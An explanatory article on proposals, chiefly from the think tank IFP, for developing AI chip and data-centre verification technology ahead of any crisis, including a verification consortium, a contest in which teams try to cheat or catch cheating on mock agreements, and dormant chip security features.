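In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In a report written in response, the think tank IFP doubts some of the letter's reasoning but agrees that governments should develop verification technology before they need it.

Its main proposal on verification is an AI Verification Consortium. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, would lead it together with industry. The consortium would decide what governments need to verify and by when, pay for research, and give teams access to AI hardware they could take apart and break. It would also organise construction of a pilot data centre whose workloads outsiders could check.

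The most unusual part is a contest in which each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved someone else had cheated. The contest would reveal early some of the attacks that a crash programme would have little time to look for. But a few teams competing for prizes could not reproduce everything a government might try over several years.

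IFP also wants the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to pay for complete prototypes. It cites Project Vela, in which the agency developed ways to detect Soviet violations of the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

Other proposals concern things that could not be obtained quickly after a crisis, even with more money. Scher and Thiergart list secure data centres that rival countries would both trust, records of where existing chips are, and chips that can run AI models but are useless for training them. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that foreign inspectors could one day enter them. This is much cheaper to do when a company is choosing a site than after it has built there.

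CNAS suggests rewarding chip firms that move early. The Commerce Department could promise them access to certain export markets if they built in specified security features, which would fund the research without public money.

A finished design would not stay ready for long. Its layout fits one manufacturing process and one accelerator, and chip companies replace both every few years. Somebody would have to adapt and retest the security circuit for each generation. Otherwise the design could be unready when needed, like the American standby vaccine plants, which had too little regular work to stay in practice.

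Selling chips with the security features built in is one way to keep the design current. CNAS notes that chips could carry these features for years before any government switched them on. If every new chip had them from two years before a crisis, the stock formula implies that 75% of the world's computing power would have them when the crisis began if computing power doubles each year, and 89% if it triples. Governments could then start with a software update instead of ordering new chips, and the ban on new purchases that would ruin a programme begun later would not harm this one.

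Dormant features also carry risks. Attackers would have the same two years to study them, although designers could use any published attacks to improve the next generation. Foreign buyers might see a hidden off switch and look for another supplier. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and they advise particular caution with mechanisms that can enforce rules as well as check them. A company could reduce these risks by first building in only the ability to prove what a chip is and what it is running. If a crisis then made governments want an off switch, they would have to wait for another generation of chips.
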